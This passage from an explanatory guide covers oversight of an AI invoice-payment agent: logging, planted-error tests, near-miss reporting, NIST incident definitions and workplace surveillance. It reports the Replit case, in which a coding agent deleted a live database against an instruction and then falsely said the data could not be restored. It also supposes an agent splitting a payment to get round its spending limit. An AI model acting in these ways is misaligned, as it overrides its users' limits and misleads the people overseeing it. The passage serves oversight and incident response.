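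Some corrections never appear as overrides. Ahmed and colleagues describe "invisible compensatory labor", the work people do to keep a shared process running when communication breaks down. A clerk who knows that the agent can't read one supplier's dates might retype them every week before the agent processes the invoice. The log then shows a perfect match each time. The owner can learn about this only by asking the clerks, and might otherwise conclude that the agent can work without them.

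Too many alerts can also make an agent look more accurate to a manager than it is. If an update raises alerts from 40 a month to 400, the overseer may begin to dismiss them without looking, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue. The override rate per alert would then fall.

Planted errors avoid many of these problems because the reviewer knows the right answers. But people are worse at finding errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people who searched cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. The invoice agent's error rate is also one in 100. If the reviewer adds 20 faulty invoices to a monthly sample of 200, about one invoice in ten will be wrong, and the overseer may catch a far larger share of the errors than in an ordinary month. Spreading the planted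 errors over several months makes the test more realistic but delays the result.

Near-miss counts are almost useless as a target. If the owner praises the team for a month without near misses, the team can earn the same praise again by not reporting any. A sudden rise in reports after a training session is usually good news. The reports are more valuable than their number, since each one describes a way the checks almost failed.

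The trigger list for the invoice team might include a new model, a new permission, a higher limit, a change of overseer, a large rise in volume, or a new answer to any question on the Hughes and Habli checklist. NIST suggests that organisations have ways to communicate and acknowledge substantial changes to AI systems. Software can compare the model version in each day's log with the one in the inventory and alert the owner if they differ. It can't detect that the overseer has gradually stopped phoning suppliers, so the record also needs a quarterly review, even if nothing seems to have changed.

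### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI coding agent made by Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

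In such a case, a good log could show which command deleted the data, when it ran, which account ran it, and whether it ran after the instruction to stop. The system's own records could also show that a backup existed, whatever the agent wrote about it. The agent's messages are weak evidence of anything except what it told Lemkin.

The log could not show why the agent did it. When Lemkin asked, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A person in that position might plausibly write the same, but a language model can produce the sentence whether or not anything like panic took place. Investigators can learn more from the permissions. The ban on changes was an instruction in a chat, and evidently nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which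 it could do without knowing why the agent deleted the data.

The case also shows why a log should be kept where the agent can add entries but not edit or erase them, since an agent with enough access to delete a database could also delete a log stored in the same place. Most of the public evidence about the Replit incident is Lemkin's posts and screenshots and Masad's replies, so outsiders have to rely largely on the two parties for the order of events.

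Keeping a log does not guarantee that anyone can use it. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency wants federal bodies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs when an attack happens. The invoice company can easily test its own log by giving the reviewer an old payment number and timing how long it takes to reconstruct what happened. If it takes two days, the company should fix the log before it needs to investigate a fraud.

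### NIST's 2026 publications on incidents

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The agencies say some may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. One of their examples is an unauthorised financial transaction. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

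The Replit deletion appears to fit the definition, since the agent broke an explicit instruction and nobody had told it to delete anything. The forged invoice doesn't fit, because the agent paid within its permissions at the time and a fraudster had deceived it. The agencies also exclude actions caused by an attacker who inserts instructions into text an agent reads, because they count those actions as instructed. But if the invoice agent, unprompted, split a $6,000 bill into two payments to stay under its $5,000 limit, that would probably be a control incident. If the bank's software blocked the second payment, the case might be a near miss, or still an incident because the agent had already got round the limit once.

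This definition helps separate an agent that exceeds its authority from one that somebody has tricked, because the two need different fixes. It is too narrow a basis for deciding what the invoice company should report internally, since a supplier who hasn't been paid needs help in either case. The company should file an incident report for every wrong payment and mark control incidents in a field on the form.

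The response practices include collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, shutting down undesired activity, and verifying containment before the agent resumes work. For the invoice team, the overseer should suspend payments at once. Then, before anyone restarts or repairs the agent, someone should copy the log, the agent's instructions, the model version and the documents the agent had read. A vendor that immediately installs a new model in response to a complaint may fix the fault but destroy the best evidence of its cause.

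How long the company should keep evidence depends on how late a problem can be discovered. The EU's six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems would cover the supplier's complaint after three weeks, but not a dispute that begins two years later. The company can simply keep the log of a payment for as long as it keeps the payment record. In the Playbook, NIST also suggests deciding what to preserve when an organisation retires an AI system, and its examples include predictions, explanations, and usernames and passwords. The company should keep a record of which accounts the agent used but cancel the passwords, because a working login for unmonitored software is an obvious target for thieves.

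The last three October practices are coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. NIST's slides from a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define sharing as a continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and others, and reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. After the forged invoice, the company would contact its bank and the supplier, report the fraud to the police, and make any other report the law requires. Telling the vendor is closer to sharing, and it could protect other companies that use the same agent.

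Responsibilities for handling AI incidents are still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a bulletin from November 2, 2026, lists evidence collection, information sharing, and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. NIST also plans to update *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, its general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. According to NIST's *AI Incident Management*, separate work will cover misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. An $8,000 payment is far less serious than that, so the invoice company should use its contract with the vendor to settle who keeps which logs and how quickly the vendor must hand them over.

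### Paperwork and surveillance

People who already have too much to do may fill in records without thinking. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation takes time and money, can delay releases, and becomes harder to keep current as it becomes more thorough. They advise making the work manageable, sharing it among several people and doing it continuously. This is sensible for a company that builds models, but a team of six would do better to write less. Its log is automatic, its configuration record fits on a page, and the owner can probably update the register in half an hour a month. The owner should delete any field that has never affected a decision.

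Mandatory forms can also give a false impression of safety. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals in different countries, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after the hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. When Ontario later required its hospitals to use checklists, they reported almost complete compliance, but a 2014 study found no significant fall in deaths. The two studies differed in many ways, including how much training and support the hospitals had, but they suggest that a completed form is poor evidence that people carried out the checks on it. For the invoice team, testing whether people catch planted errors gives better evidence of checking than a signed record.

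Surveillance is at least as serious a concern. A log that can show how long a clerk looked at a forged invoice can also show how long every clerk looks at every invoice, and managers may be tempted to use it to rank their staff. In the EU, an AI system used to evaluate workers in this way could be classed as high-risk. Ranking would also make the records less reliable. Clerks who know that the company measures their viewing time will keep invoices open on the screen while they do something else, and clerks who expect punishment for near misses will stop reporting them.

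Aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots and others in the United States can send confidential reports of safety problems to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator may not use those reports to punish them, except for accidents or crimes. The invoice company could adopt a similar rule for near misses. It could also give managers only team totals from the log, and let the reviewer open an individual's entries only after an incident. The entries shouldn't be completely anonymous, because the company couldn't establish whether the overseer had made the phone call. Before staff start working with the agent, they should know what the log contains and who can read it.

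### Whether documentation changes decisions

There is little direct evidence that such records lead people to make better decisions. Amironesei and Dunietz write that staff "often behave differently" when they expect documentation to make their decisions visible, but they cite no study for this. The claim is plausible. In some of the older experiments on automation bias, people checked more carefully when they expected to answer for their accuracy, although having to explain a decision to someone is different from recording it in a file that may never be read.

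In the closest experiment, from 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while working with it. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, a document that explains where the data came from and what it contains. They read it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This suggests that a clear document can help people notice a problem. But there were few participants and the task lasted a single session, so the experiment can't show whether documents prevent harm in ordinary work. It also didn't test the effect of writing a document.

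No study appears to have tested configuration records for teams that include an AI system. A company with many such teams could test them by introducing the record in half of the teams, chosen at random, and comparing how many planted errors each half catches and how quickly it can explain a wrong payment. The invoice company has only one team, but it can note each time someone consulted the record and then acted differently, such as by refusing the agent a new permission. If this doesn't happen in a year, the company should shorten the record or change its contents.
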